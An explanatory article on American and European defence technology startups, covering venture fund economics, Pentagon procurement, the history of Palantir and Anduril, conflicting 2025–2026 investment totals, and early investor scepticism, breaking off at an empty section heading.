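# Defence technology startups and the change in investor and founder attitudes to military work

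## Startups, venture funds and how armed forces buy

A defence technology startup is a young, investor-funded company whose main customers are armed forces or intelligence agencies. These companies make products ranging from drones and missiles to software that sorts intelligence reports. They were rare in the 2000s and 2010s, when most American venture investors considered the military a poor customer and many Silicon Valley engineers did not want to work for it. By 2026 defence had become one of the largest areas of venture investment, and investors valued Anduril Industries, the best known of the new companies, at tens of billions of dollars.

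A venture fund needs a few of its companies to grow enormously within about ten years. A defence ministry buys slowly, from a budget that a legislature must approve, and for many weapons it is the only customer a company can lawfully sell to in its own country. Much of the argument about the sector is about whether armed forces can buy enough, and quickly enough, to repay the funds.

### How a venture fund works

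A venture fund pools money to buy shares in young companies. According to the National Venture Capital Association, the American industry's trade body, the fund is usually a limited partnership that lasts ten years and can be extended by a year or two (NVCA, 2026). The venture firm, or general partner, chooses the companies. The money comes from limited partners: pension funds, university endowments, the investment offices of rich families and, increasingly, state-owned funds from the Gulf and Singapore. Limited partners have no part in day-to-day decisions, but they can set conditions before they commit money. One such condition is an exclusion clause, which bars the fund from certain investments, such as weapons.

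The general partner calls for the money in instalments, mostly over the first three to five years, and charges an annual fee, typically 2 percent of the sum committed. When investments pay off, the limited partners first get their capital back and usually a minimum return on it. The general partner then takes about a fifth of the profit. In NVCA's example, a fund turns $100 million into $300 million; the venture firm keeps about $40 million and the limited partners receive about $260 million.

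Startups raise money in rounds (seed, then Series A, Series B and so on), and each round puts a price on the company. Suppose a fund pays $10 million for new shares in a company that both sides agree is worth $40 million before the round. The company is then valued at $50 million and the fund owns 20 percent, although it has paid only $10 million. The fund's shares also tend to carry rights that the founders' and employees' shares lack, such as first claim on the proceeds of a sale. Headline valuations therefore overstate a company's fair value by about 50 percent, according to research by Gornall and Strebulaev that NVCA cites.

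A venture fund turns its shares into cash mainly through an exit, meaning a sale of the company or a stock market listing. Sales are far more common, and listings take longer. The American companies that went public in 2025 did so a median of 7.85 years after first raising venture money, a record wait that leaves little time to spare in a ten-year fund. A fund can also sell its shares to another investor while the company stays private. These secondary sales came to about $106 billion in 2025, by NVCA's count, roughly as much as either listings or disclosed acquisitions, but shares in a few well-known companies dominated the trade.

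Most venture investments disappoint, and a fund depends on the exceptions. *Entrepreneurship as Experimentation*, by Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, recounts the standard example. Sequoia Capital put $12.5 million into Google in 1999, and by 2005 its stake was worth more than $4 billion, 320 times what it paid. A Thought Economics piece of the same title summarises their figures for startups that received venture capital between 1985 and 2009. About 55 percent ended at a loss, while some 6 percent returned more than five times the investment and produced over half of all gross returns. According to the NVCA, the best one to three companies in a successful fund may bring in more than all the rest together.

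The return a fund is aiming for and the share it owns of each company limit which companies it can back. If a fund hopes to return $300 million and will own 10 percent of its best company at exit, that company has to be worth $3 billion for the one holding to return the full amount. A supplier with steady government contracts of $20 million a year may be a good business but too small to be of use to such a fund.

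### How the Pentagon buys

Most of these companies hope to sell to the US Department of Defense, commonly called the Pentagon and, since September 2025, also the Department of War. For fiscal year 2027, the department asked Congress for $413.1 billion to buy weapons and equipment and another $343.7 billion for research, development and testing, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 Defense Budget* (2026).

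The military has followed the same basic steps to buy systems for decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions* lists three: identifying a need, setting a budget and acquiring the system. In practice, the last step involves a competition, a contract and then production.

The buying process begins with a requirement, a written statement of what a military service needs. For many years, a joint process called the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) had to validate the important ones. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it abolished in 2025, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Axes JCIDS In New Memo Aimed At Accelerating Requirements Process*. Requirements favour companies that already know what the military wants. An engineer who has built something useful that the military hasn't thought to ask for has no requirement to answer.

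Congress funds development and procurement separately, and a major programme normally moves from one to the other after a formal review called Milestone C. Under the policy of full funding, Congress approves the whole cost of a missile or an aircraft in a single year, even if the work will take several (Congressional Research Service, *Defense Primer*, 2026). The Pentagon then usually has three years to commit the funds, or five for ships.

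A programme of record is a military purchase with its own approved line in the budget. The F-35 fighter, for example, is already in the Pentagon's long-term plans, so its supporters do not have to find spare money for it each year. Companies value this status because it makes repeat orders likely.

Once a requirement and a budget are in place, companies compete. In 2024, for instance, the Air Force cut the number of competitors from five to two for an uncrewed aircraft meant to fly alongside its fighters. Large competitions usually go to prime contractors, established companies that hold major military contracts directly and hire other firms to do part of the work. Lockheed Martin is the prime contractor for the F-35. About a quarter of the contract value in programmes of that kind goes to smaller firms, according to *Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024).

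The type of contract determines who pays if the work costs more than expected. A cost-plus contract repays the supplier's costs and adds a fee. If the agreed fee is $8 million, a company that spends $100 million developing a radar receives $108 million, and if its costs rise to $130 million it receives $138 million. A fixed-price contract sets the price in advance, so a company that agrees to supply a batch of drones for $10 million and spends $12 million loses $2 million. Cost-plus terms suit work that nobody can price beforehand, but they give the supplier little reason to economise. Fixed-price terms reward efficiency but can ruin a company that underestimates its costs. Large contractors have recently been reluctant to accept fixed-price terms, according to a research summary in a newsletter from the Naval Postgraduate School (2026).

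The headline figure in a contract announcement is often a ceiling, not the amount the government has legally committed, which is called an obligation. A contract "worth up to" $1 billion may begin with obligations of a few million dollars, and the total may never rise much above that.

Production is the last stage and often comes very late. *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, says a major programme is expected to take more than 12 years to deliver its first usable capability. That is longer than the normal life of a venture fund. The report attributes the delay to a habit of committing large sums before testing whether the design works. In April 2026 the Space Force cancelled a new ground control system for GPS satellites after more than 13 years of development and more than $7 billion in spending.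 However, the 12-year figure applies to the costliest programmes, such as fighters, warships and nuclear missiles. Startups mostly sell products such as small drones and software, which can reach soldiers much sooner.

Defence startups tend to struggle after their first success. Many run out of money in the "valley of death", the period between a working prototype and a large order. An Army unit might see a company's drone, like it and want hundreds, but have no budget to buy them. If the next opening in the Pentagon's plans is two years away, the company has to keep paying salaries every month until then.

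In *From Innovation Ecosystem to Industrial Base* (2026), an essay for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Brian Katz argues that many startups now reach production but depend on annual purchases in the tens of millions of dollars and never get into a programme of record. New products seldom bring new money, so buying them usually means cutting an older weapon that has defenders in the services and in Congress. Katz works for Vannevar, a venture-backed defence company, so he has an interest in money moving to newer suppliers. Startups' share of the Pentagon's contract obligations is still small, according to the essay, at 1.3 percent in 2025, up from 0.6 percent the year before.

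Small research contracts help some companies through the early part of the wait. The best-known are awards from the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme, which Congress created in 1982. A first award pays for proof that an idea works, and a second, larger one pays for a demonstration. The Pentagon's share of the programme was $1.32 billion in 2018. A company needs a separate contract, not funded by SBIR, to get its product into regular military use.

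Civilian customers are another source of income while a company waits, though a missile maker has none. A dual-use company has both civilian and military buyers for its product. SpaceX, for example, launches commercial and military satellites on the same type of rocket.

The Pentagon has been trying to shorten the whole process. In November 2025 Hegseth reorganised its buying offices under portfolio acquisition executives, each the single official accountable for a group of related programmes (Lopez, 2026, *Acquisition reform means a focus on Warfighter success*). The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets these executives move money between programmes and adjust what a system has to do. In the defence law for fiscal 2026, Congress added a faster requirements process, meant to ask industry for solutions rather than prescribe them in detail, according to the House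 Armed Services Committee's *Acquisition Reform Legislative Summary*. However, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition Reform* (2025) reports that some analysts credit more than a decade of earlier reforms with improvements, while others consider them largely ineffective. GAO was still reporting the 12-year wait in June 2026.

### Silicon Valley and the military before 2017

Georges Doriot, who helped create the modern venture firm, taught at Harvard Business School and headed the US Army's Military Planning Division in the Second World War. In 1946 he set up the American Research and Development Corporation, which the National Venture Capital Association counts as the first venture firm with publicly traded shares. In 1957 the firm invested $70,000 in the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, a stake that eventually returned about $355 million.

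Also in 1957, eight engineers left William Shockley's semiconductor laboratory in California and, with help from the investor Arthur Rock, set up Fairchild Semiconductor. NVCA treats Fairchild as the template for the Silicon Valley startup. Its early business was largely military. IBM bought Fairchild transistors for the navigation computer of the B-70 bomber, and the guidance system of the Minuteman nuclear missile soon became a much bigger market. Military buyers would pay a high price for small numbers of new, very reliable parts. That income let chip makers improve their methods and lower their costs until civilian companies could afford the same components. Howell and colleagues describe the Pentagon as both a financier of American technology more generally and an important early customer for it.

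The two sides drifted apart for financial as much as political reasons. In 1979 the US Department of Labor made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital, and venture fundraising tripled within five years. Personal computers, and later the internet and the smartphone, gave startups civilian markets far larger than the military market. The private sector now pays for three-quarters of American research and development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Innovation Ecosystem* (2026). The Pentagon still spends more on research than any other organisation in the world, but it no longer sets the direction of computing or electronics.

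The Pentagon's suppliers were merging as budgets shrank after the Cold War. At a 1993 dinner known in the industry as the "Last Supper", Pentagon leaders told company executives that there would not be enough work for all of them. Northrop bought Grumman in 1994, Lockheed and Martin Marietta merged in 1995, and Boeing took over McDonnell Douglas in 1997. Howell and colleagues tracked the leading contractors from 1976 to 2019 and found that as they consolidated, the quality of their innovation declined relative to the private sector, while their profits and assets grew. Other things also changed in those years, so the mergers may not have caused the decline, but the finding still gave officials a reason to look for suppliers elsewhere.

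The separation was never complete, since small firms went on receiving about a third of the Pentagon's research and development money. But ambitious, investor-backed companies at the front of their field had largely stopped taking the armed forces as an early customer, as such companies once had. In that narrower sense, the 2000s and 2010s were an interruption, which several people in government were trying to end well before investors became interested.

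The intelligence agencies moved first, in 1999, when the CIA backed the creation of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit venture fund that invests in companies whose products the agencies might use. One of its early investments was Palantir Technologies, which Peter Thiel, Alex Karp, Stephen Cohen, Joe Lonsdale and Nathan Gettings founded in 2003. Thiel had co-founded the payments company PayPal and believed that software like its fraud detection system could help find terrorists. Venture firms showed little interest, so Thiel and his fund provided most of the first $30 million, and In-Q-Tel added about $2 million. In-Q-Tel's introductions may have mattered more than its money, since Palantir's engineers spent two years revising the product to suit working intelligence analysts.

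Palantir's software combines data that an organisation holds in separate systems so that people can search and analyse it together. The company sells one version, Gotham, to armed forces and intelligence agencies and another, Foundry, to businesses such as Airbus, so it is a dual-use company. Its shares began trading on the New York Stock Exchange in September 2020, 17 years after the company was founded. Civil liberties groups have long criticised its work for police forces, and more recently they have criticised its role in combining government data on Americans.

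The Pentagon opened an office in Silicon Valley in 2015, now called the Defense Innovation Unit, to find commercial products that could solve military problems. Defense Secretary Ashton Carter wanted access to startups, which he called the leading edge of commercial innovation. Until 2018 the Air Force's SBIR competitions for small firms set narrow topics, such as finding a substitute for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. From that year it let small firms propose any technology they thought it could use. So many similar routes into the military were created that they became confusing. The Pentagon's directory of innovation organisations has 294 entries, and in January 2026 Hegseth complained of "a maze of competing front doors".

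Anduril came out of the same circle of people as Palantir. Trae Stephens, a former Palantir employee who had joined Thiel's venture firm, Founders Fund, was looking for a defence startup to invest in. He found almost no venture-backed companies that worked closely with the government, apart from Palantir and the rocket company SpaceX. In 2017 he started Anduril with Matt Grimm, Joe Chen, Brian Schimpf and Palmer Luckey, who had created the Oculus virtual reality headset and sold the company to Facebook. Schimpf, who also came from Palantir, became chief executive. Founders Fund supplied the first money. It was not obviously a good time to start a defence company. The following year, Google employees protested against their company's part in Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to analyse drone video with AI.

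Anduril's first product was a surveillance tower, which the US border agency tried out in Texas and near San Diego. The towers ran on Lattice, software that combines readings from many sensors, picks out people, vehicles or aircraft, and shows them to an operator on one display. Lattice now links most of what Anduril sells, including small reconnaissance drones, interceptors that ram other drones, cruise missiles, underwater vehicles and an uncrewed jet. Several of these came from companies Anduril bought. By 2026 Anduril had about 7,000 employees.

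Luckey's idea was to build weapons somewhat like the Oculus headset, with inexpensive hardware and sophisticated software. Anduril also prefers to develop a product with its investors' money and then offer it for sale, whereas a traditional prime contractor would wait for a requirement and a cost-plus contract. If the product fails or nobody orders it, the company and its investors bear the loss.

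## How much has been invested and what the totals count

Estimates of how much investors put into defence startups in 2025 range from $9.6 billion to $49.9 billion, mainly because the firms that compile the figures define a defence company differently. They all count Anduril, but they disagree about whether to count companies that make batteries, rent out computers or launch satellites, whose customers may be mostly civilian.

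Commercial data firms compile these totals by tracking funding rounds in private companies. The totals measure what investors paid for shares. They exclude government payments for products, which are revenue.

### What each total includes

PitchBook, a data firm that many venture investors use, has the widest count. Defense News (2026) reported PitchBook's 2025 total as $49.1 billion in January. A few weeks later, *Defense Tech VC Trends* (Javaheri, 2026) gave it as $49.9 billion over 966 deals. The count includes dual-use companies, even those that sell mainly to civilians. *Vertical Snapshot* (Javaheri, 2025) lists PitchBook's categories, which include quantum computing, biotechnology, semiconductors, space, and renewable energy.

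The total for the 12 months to June 2025 covers much more than weapons. Of the $54.8 billion invested, $16.5 billion went to advanced computing and software, $10.5 billion to autonomous systems, the category for drones and uncrewed boats, and $4.6 billion to renewable energy. PitchBook's "defense-specific" category, which covers missiles, hypersonic flight and directed-energy weapons such as lasers, received $564 million, or about 1 percent. Weapons makers as a whole received more than that, because many of them build drones, which are counted under autonomous systems.

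CB Insights, a competitor of PitchBook, counted $17.9 billion for 2025, little more than a third of PitchBook's total. Both include dual-use companies but classify them differently. Struta (2026), writing for S&P Global Market Intelligence, gives $29 billion for "defense-focused" startups, though the companies named as raising the most include Stoke Space, a rocket maker.

Crunchbase, another data firm, counts only companies in its military, national security and law enforcement categories. Its total for 2025 was $9.6 billion, according to Cryptorank's *Sector Snapshot* (2026), a repost of a Crunchbase News article. PitchBook also has a narrower count, which the Financial Times put at $9.95 billion.

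| Count | Total for 2025 | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| PitchBook, broad | $49.9 billion | Companies in 11 fields of technology, many with mainly civilian customers |
| S&P Global | $29 billion | Startups it considers defence-focused, including some space companies |
| CB Insights | $17.9 billion | Defence and dual-use companies, by its own classification |
| PitchBook, narrow | $9.95 billion | A smaller selection of companies |
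| Crunchbase | $9.6 billion | Military, national security and law enforcement companies |

Lambda, a dual-use company that rents out computing power for AI, raised $1.5 billion in late 2025. PitchBook's broad count includes this among the quarter's largest defence rounds, but Crunchbase evidently left it out. According to Defense News, Crunchbase's three largest rounds of the year for mainly defence-focused startups were those of Anduril, Helsing (a German maker of battlefield AI software) and Saronic (a Texan builder of uncrewed boats). Helsing and Saronic each raised less than half as much as Lambda. Including Lambda would have increased Crunchbase's total by about 16 percent.

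PitchBook's narrow count would presumably exclude Lambda too, as would S&P Global's if the company applies its label strictly. CB Insights might or might not include it, because it counts dual-use companies but decides for itself which ones qualify.

The broad total is useful to a ministry that wants to know which new technologies it might be able to buy. But a fund can buy shares in Lambda without deciding to back military work, so the narrower counts are better evidence of whether investors have changed their minds about defence.

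### Totals by year

The figures below are in billions of dollars. Each column is a separate count, so the difference between numbers in two columns does not measure growth. PitchBook has two columns because it revised its figures.

| Year | PitchBook, broad, as of August 2025 | PitchBook, broad, later releases | Crunchbase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 17.9 | – | – |
| 2020 | 20.7 | – | 1.6 |
| 2021 | 50.9 | – | 3.9 |
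| 2022 | 34.1 | – | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 2023 | 28.1 | – | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 2024 | 37.9 | 27.3 | 2.8 to 3.8 |
| 2025 | 28.4 (six months) | 49.9 | 9.6 |
| 2026 | – | about 75 (nine months) | 14.6 (five months) |

The two firms' totals show different trends. PitchBook's broad total more than doubled in 2021, when venture investment of every kind was booming, and then fell by almost half over two years. Crunchbase's total, which covers companies with a clear military or security purpose, also rose in 2021 but then stayed roughly level until it rose sharply in 2025.

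In 2020, before the boom, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, found that very little private investment in AI was going to military uses. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (Bowne, 2023), a doctoral thesis, likewise describes AI as a technology that commercial companies mostly fund and develop for civilian purposes. PitchBook's broad count for 2020 shows $20.7 billion going into defence technology, but this is compatible with CSET's finding because the count includes many civilian businesses whose technology an army could use. For the same reason, comparing CSET's finding with PitchBook's latest total does not measure growth.

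PitchBook's revisions make even its own totals hard to compare. In August 2025 it put the 2024 total at $37.9 billion, but by February 2026 it had cut this to $27.3 billion. It had probably reclassified some companies, since the deals had closed long before. The law firm White & Case reports in *Boots off the ground* (2026) that investment rose by 83 percent in 2025. That is correct if the revised 2024 total is used, but with the original total the rise would be 32 percent.

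The claim that 2025 was a record year has the same weakness. PitchBook's August 2025 series shows $50.9 billion for 2021, slightly more than its later total for 2025, so 2025 is a record only if PitchBook also reduced its 2021 figure. Crunchbase's count does show a record, with a 2025 total well over twice that of any earlier year.

Growth since 2020 also depends heavily on the definition. Crunchbase's total grew sixfold between 2020 and 2025, while S&P Global's almost tripled. The Washington Times (2026) reported in June that investment had reached nine times its 2020 level, which matches Crunchbase's total for the first five months of 2026 divided by its total for all of 2020.

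Venture investment overall also grew in 2025, mostly because of AI, so some increase in defence was to be expected. Comparable figures from CB Insights show that equity funding for all startups rose by 47 percent to $469.3 billion, while defence funding rose by 145 percent. This raised defence's share of the total from about 2.3 percent to 3.8 percent.

### The first nine months of 2026

Investors put $19.8 billion into 262 deals in the first quarter of 2026, according to PitchBook figures reported in Fortune (Garfinkle, 2026, *The defense tech boom has become a bubble*). In the third quarter they put $37.9 billion into 269 deals, 117.5 percent more money than in the second (Garfinkle, 2026, *Defense tech VC hit a record $37.9 billion last quarter*). That implies about $17.4 billion for the second quarter and about $75 billion for the first nine months, 50 percent more than in all of 2025.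 The third-quarter figure happens to equal PitchBook's original total for all of 2024, so the two are easy to confuse.

Investment has grown mostly because deals have become larger, while the number of deals has changed much less. PitchBook counted between 225 and 253 deals in each quarter of 2025, not far below the 2026 figures. The average deal grew from about $52 million in 2025 to $76 million in the first quarter of 2026 and $141 million in the third.

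The latest figures may well change. PitchBook's first release of each quarter's numbers is preliminary, as its *Defense Tech* page explains, and later revisions can be large. In August 2025 PitchBook gave $9.3 billion for the first quarter of that year, but Fortune's July 2026 article puts the same quarter at about $17 billion. Either PitchBook has since added companies or the article is mistaken. Investment more than doubled in a year if the lower figure is right, but rose by about a sixth if the higher one is.

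Worldwide venture investment was $330.9 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to KPMG's *Venture Pulse* (2026), and $170.9 billion in the third, as reported in Financial News' *AI megadeals drive venture capital to $170.9bn in third quarter* (2026). PitchBook's defence totals equal about 6 percent and 22 percent of those sums. The second share is high partly because the worldwide total had nearly halved, and partly because the broad count includes AI, chip and space companies that would have raised money without any military customers.

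Crunchbase recorded $14.6 billion of investment in the first five months of 2026, about 50% more than in all of 2025. The money came in 107 rounds, compared with 206 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate of rounds was about a quarter higher. This is the firmer evidence that investment in companies built around military and security work has grown quickly.

Some of the best-known numbers from 2026 do not belong in any of these totals. *Anduril tender values the company at $90bn, up from $61bn in May* (Dina, 2026) reports that the $90 billion valuation comes from an October offer to buy $1.3 billion of shares from employees. The money from such a sale goes to the employees, so the company gets no new capital. In July Anduril was also discussing a new funding round at a valuation of about $100 billion, according to *Anduril in talks to raise funding at about $100 billion valuation* (Jeans and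 Wang, 2026), but money still under discussion does not count as investment.

### How much depends on a few rounds

A few companies account for much of the money in counts that define the sector narrowly. Anduril raised $1.5 billion in 2024, about half of the roughly $3 billion that Crunchbase counted for the whole sector that year, according to Fortune (2025).

In 2026 the largest rounds in Crunchbase's data were Anduril's $5 billion, Shield AI's $2 billion and Saronic's $1.75 billion. Shield AI makes software that flies aircraft without a pilot. The Washington Times confirms Anduril's $5 billion, but the Crunchbase article gives the company's valuation as $30.5 billion, which dates from its 2025 round. The correct valuation is $61 billion, as Tech Times' *Defense Tech Funding Smashes Records* (2026) and Fortune report. CFi.CN (2026), a Chinese financial news site, puts Shield AI's round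 at $1.5 billion rather than $2 billion.

The following figures are Crunchbase's totals without the largest rounds, in billions of dollars. The rounds excluded for 2025 are Anduril's $2.5 billion, Helsing's $695 million and Saronic's $600 million.

| Period | Total | Without Anduril | Without the three largest rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 9.6 | 7.1 | 5.8 |
| January to May 2026 | 14.6 | 9.6 | 5.9 |

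The three largest rounds made up about 40 percent of the money invested in 2025 and 60 percent in early 2026. If Shield AI raised only $1.5 billion, and Crunchbase's total is too high by the difference, the early 2026 share falls to 59 percent.

A few giant deals explain why the headline total is so high, but the rest of the sector grew as well. Without the three largest rounds of 2026, startups raised about as much in the first five months of the year as in all of 2025. The remaining 104 rounds averaged $56 million, roughly twice the average for the remaining rounds of 2025.

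PitchBook's broad total depends less on any one defence company, as Anduril's 2025 round was only 5 percent of it. But about 87 percent of the money that year went to companies at the two latest stages of venture funding. Seed rounds received $1.1 billion and early-stage rounds $5.2 billion, so the market for a first-time founder seeking money is much smaller than the total.

Investment in individual product markets can be even more concentrated. PitchBook counted $729 million for uncrewed surface vessels in its figures to June 2025, nearly double the total for 2024. Saronic raised $600 million in February 2025, so that one funding round probably accounts for most of the $729 million.

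Venture investment as a whole is also concentrated in a few large deals. American companies of all kinds raised $267.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and the five largest deals accounted for 73.2 percent of it, according to PitchBook-NVCA (2026). Axios (2026) reported that more than 81 percent of American venture money in the first half of the year went into deals of at least $100 million.

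### The United States and Europe

American defence startups raised $14.2 billion in 2025 and European ones raised $2.48 billion, according to CB Insights. The American total nearly tripled from the year before, while the European total rose by 38 percent. There were 155 deals in the United States and 100 in Europe, though the number of deals grew faster in Europe. The average deal was worth about $92 million in the United States and about $25 million in Europe.

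Defense News attributes part of the difference to a few large American rounds, such as those of Anduril and Saronic. Without these two companies' rounds and Helsing's in Europe, American companies raised about $11.1 billion and European ones $1.8 billion. The ratio of American to European funding is then about the same or slightly higher, so the American lead evidently extends to companies much smaller than Anduril.

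European totals, like worldwide ones, depend on the definition used. Dealroom, a data firm that specialises in European startups, supplied two figures for 2025. The figure it published with the NATO Innovation Fund (2026), a venture fund backed by NATO countries, was $8.7 billion for "defence, security and resilience", including $2.9 billion for British companies and $2.1 billion for German ones. Its figure for defence startups alone was $2.6 billion, close to CB Insights' figure for Europe.

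On the narrower basis, European defence startups had raised $7.4 billion in 2026 by 20 September, nearly three times as much as in all of 2025. Defence accounted for 11.1 percent of European venture investment, up from 4 percent a year earlier, according to Tech.eu's *European defencetech hits record $7.4B as investment nearly triples in 2026* (2026). Europe was still well behind the United States, where the year's three largest defence rounds by the end of May alone came to $8.75 billion.

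Europe's funding is also concentrated. Helsing's July round, which CFi.CN puts at $1.8 billion, accounts for almost a quarter of the European total. Nexithon Technologies' *Europe’s $10.5B defence tech boom and the exit gap underneath it* (2026) attributes just over 85 percent of the funding to seven rounds of more than $1 billion each, but that figure is wrong, because seven such rounds would come to at least $7 billion, or about 95 percent of the total.

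American investors supply 47 percent of funding for European defence startups, according to Nexithon Technologies. PitchBook reported in June that deals with at least one foreign investor made up 98 percent of the value of European defence investment in 2026. The second figure is higher because it counts the full value of each of those deals. If an American fund puts $10 million into a $100 million round, for example, PitchBook counts all $100 million.

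## Why most investors stayed away at first

Most venture investors avoided defence startups in the 2010s because they did not expect to make money from them. Some also had moral objections, or managed funds with exclusion clauses, but these seem to have mattered less. In the Defense News article *'The math doesn't make sense'*, Mehta (2020) interviewed three investors who had backed defence companies. One of them, Katherine Boyle of the venture firm General Catalyst, thought people exaggerated the cultural divide. She attributed the reluctance to "math and history".

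Sceptical investors had six main objections. Defence had one dominant buyer, sales took years, hardware was expensive to develop, revenue was irregular, a few incumbents held much of the business, and hardly any startup had produced a large exit.

### How large a success a fund needs

To triple its money, a $500 million venture fund must return $1.5 billion. If it owns 15 percent of its best company at exit, and that company alone has to supply the return, the company must be worth $10 billion. Tripling the money is not an especially ambitious target. Trae Stephens of Anduril told Defense News that money invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, roughly triples over ten years, and a venture fund has to beat that to be worth investing in.

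To be worth $10 billion, the company needs yearly sales of $1 billion if investors value it at ten times revenue, or $5 billion if they value it at two times revenue. The Pentagon awarded $375.4 billion in prime contracts in fiscal 2011, according to RAND, a research organisation, so $5 billion would have been about 1.3 percent of the total. All startups together had reached only that share by 2025.

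Sceptics tended to value defence companies at a low multiple of revenue. Ross Fubini, whose firm XYZ was one of Anduril's first investors, recalls in Asplund's *The biggest mistake defense startups make* that traditional investors told him defence companies "trade at two x revenue". He thinks the multiple is low because the government pays for much of the development work, so the contractor takes little risk and earns a modest margin.

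Anduril chose to pay for development itself. If a product sold, the company would earn a higher margin than a contractor on cost-plus terms, and investors might value it more like a technology company. In 2017, there was very little evidence that this plan would work.

Stephens used the sale of Blackbird Technologies to show why an apparent success could be too small to matter to a large fund. Raytheon bought Blackbird, which made specialised communications equipment, for about $420 million in 2014. Government officials often cited the sale as proof that defence could reward venture investors. But a 15 percent stake would have brought in $63 million, about an eighth of a $500 million fund's capital. The same stake would have returned more than a $50 million fund's entire capital. The size of such returns was therefore a bigger obstacle for the largest Silicon Valley firms than for venture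 investors in general.

### A single buyer and its many budgets

The Lexington Institute, a think tank, describes the defence market as a monopsony (a market with one buyer) served by a few prime contractors. It says returns on defence work are substantially lower than on comparable civilian work. A weapons startup that the Pentagon turned down might have no other customer.

Optimists replied that the one buyer was enormous. Fubini gives the size of the market and the quality of the founders as the two reasons to back Anduril, since neither he nor the founders knew exactly what the company would make.

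The size of the defence budget is a poor guide to what a startup can sell. Sanders calls the Pentagon a collection of "micro markets", in which two programme managers across the hall from each other may buy in completely different ways. Of a budget of roughly $800 billion, he counts about $150 billion for procurement and nearly as much for research and development. About three-quarters of that goes to large traditional programmes such as ships and missiles. Sanders later worked for Forterra, which makes self-driving military vehicles, and put the company's whole market at about $4 billion. The Pentagon's market for small drones was in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

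These estimates date from after 2023, and the markets were presumably smaller in 2017. At two times revenue, even a company that captured all $4 billion of spending on ground robots would be worth only $8 billion, too little for the fund in the example. Sanders sees two solutions, making several products or finding civilian customers as well. Anduril chose to make several products, and it sold first to the Department of Homeland Security, which runs the border agency, so it did not depend on the Pentagon in its early years.

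### Slow sales and irregular revenue

There was strong evidence that selling to the Pentagon was slow. GAO's *Military Acquisitions* (2017) drew on interviews with 12 innovative companies that did little business with the Pentagon. One had compared its own proposals and found that a Pentagon proposal took 25 full-time employees, 12 months and millions of dollars, while a commercial proposal for a similar product took three part-time employees, two months and thousands of dollars. The companies also complained about unstable budgets, inexperienced contracting staff and demands for their intellectual property. Some of the companies were well established. Inside Defense's *GAO*, a news item on the report, lists Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Palantir among them.

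Even when a startup won a government contract, most of the money could come too late. In Asplund's *Ross Fubini, Managing Partner at XYZ Capital, on the defense tech opportunity*, Fubini compares two hypothetical deals. A government contract might be worth $10 million but pay only $100,000 now and the rest in two years. Civilian customers might be worth half as much in total but pay $500,000 in the first half of the year and $1 million in the second. At the end of the first year, when the company might need to raise its next round, the civilian business would have 15 times as much revenue to show investors.

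Boyle considered a $1 million prototype contract respectable for a seed-stage company. If it grew to $10 million within 18 months, she would change her mind, because the company would then meet all her usual tests for a Series A investment. Many startups could not reach that point without outside money, but investors were waiting for them to reach it before funding them.

There were some grounds for optimism in 2017. The Pentagon's Silicon Valley office was trying to agree contracts within 60 days, under a type of agreement that avoids many of the normal purchasing rules. Executives who disliked the purchasing process still valued the government as a customer because, once won, it could provide steady business. But a quick prototype contract did not guarantee a large order, and GAO considered it too early to judge the reforms.

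Later research suggests that it was becoming harder for new companies to sell to the Pentagon. According to NCMA's *To Lure Innovators, Give Them Clarity and Time*, the share of Pentagon vendors with no previous defence business fell from about 19 percent in 2010 to 8 percent in 2019. Bresler (2024) told Congress that over 90 percent of the money for the Pentagon's first-stage SBIR awards from 2010 to 2019 went to existing government contractors. Few investors can have known these figures at the time, but the figures support the impression many had.

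### Expensive hardware and powerful incumbents

Venture investors preferred software because it costs little to copy, and Boyle put its margins at about 80 percent. A company that makes drones or sensors has to spend heavily before it sells anything. Sanders thinks the damage would have been serious if Anduril's surveillance tower had failed.

The best reply to investors' objection to hardware was that the Pentagon knew how to buy hardware and was bad at buying software. Fubini and Sanders both make this point, and Fubini says companies learned to package software so that the government could buy it as hardware. Anduril could therefore get paid for Lattice, its software, by selling a tower or a drone, and then reuse Lattice in its next product. Hardware still had the drawbacks that put investors off, but a company selling only software would have had trouble getting the Pentagon to buy it.

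Established defence contractors were a threat to startups both as competitors and as potential buyers. RAND found that ten suppliers accounted for more than a third of the Pentagon's purchases in fiscal 2011. The established contractors were also the most likely acquirers of a defence startup, and Boyle argued that they bought companies for the contracts those companies held, while acquirers in other industries would pay for new technology. A startup with a good product and few contracts could expect a low offer. John Tenet, an investor at 8VC, said that exits had been slow and that five large companies more or less monopolised the market.

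Defense News' *As tech startups catch DoD's eye, big investors are watching* (2020) gives reasons to think newcomers could compete. Stephens pointed to a law that requires the Pentagon to consider commercially available products first, and to court decisions in lawsuits that SpaceX and Palantir had brought over unfair competitions. A company could now force the Pentagon to follow its own rules, if it had enough money to sue its main customer. General Catalyst's *The Story of Anduril* (2025) lists the incumbents' difficulty in attracting the best technical staff among the firm's reasons for investing in 2017.

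### Too few successes to copy

Investors judge a market partly by the companies that have already made money in it, and in 2017 defence had only two obvious examples, SpaceX and Palantir. Founders Fund had done well from both on paper, but both were still private. SpaceX was also a launch company with many civilian customers, so it was an imperfect guide to selling weapons.

In May 2016 Buzzfeed reported that Palantir was stumbling, and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale publicly rejected the report (Hackett, 2016, *Palantir Co-Founder Bucks Buzzfeed Report That Company Is Stumbling*). An investor considering Anduril the following year could not use a public share price to judge who was right, because Palantir was still private after 14 years, longer than the normal life of a venture fund.

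Some founders agreed with the sceptics about the economics. Ryan Tseng, who founded Shield AI, told Defense News that his company had started out knowing that for venture investors "the math doesn't make sense", but had gone ahead because it believed in the work. Shield AI had still raised $50 million since 2015, and its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture firms.

### What the refusals looked like

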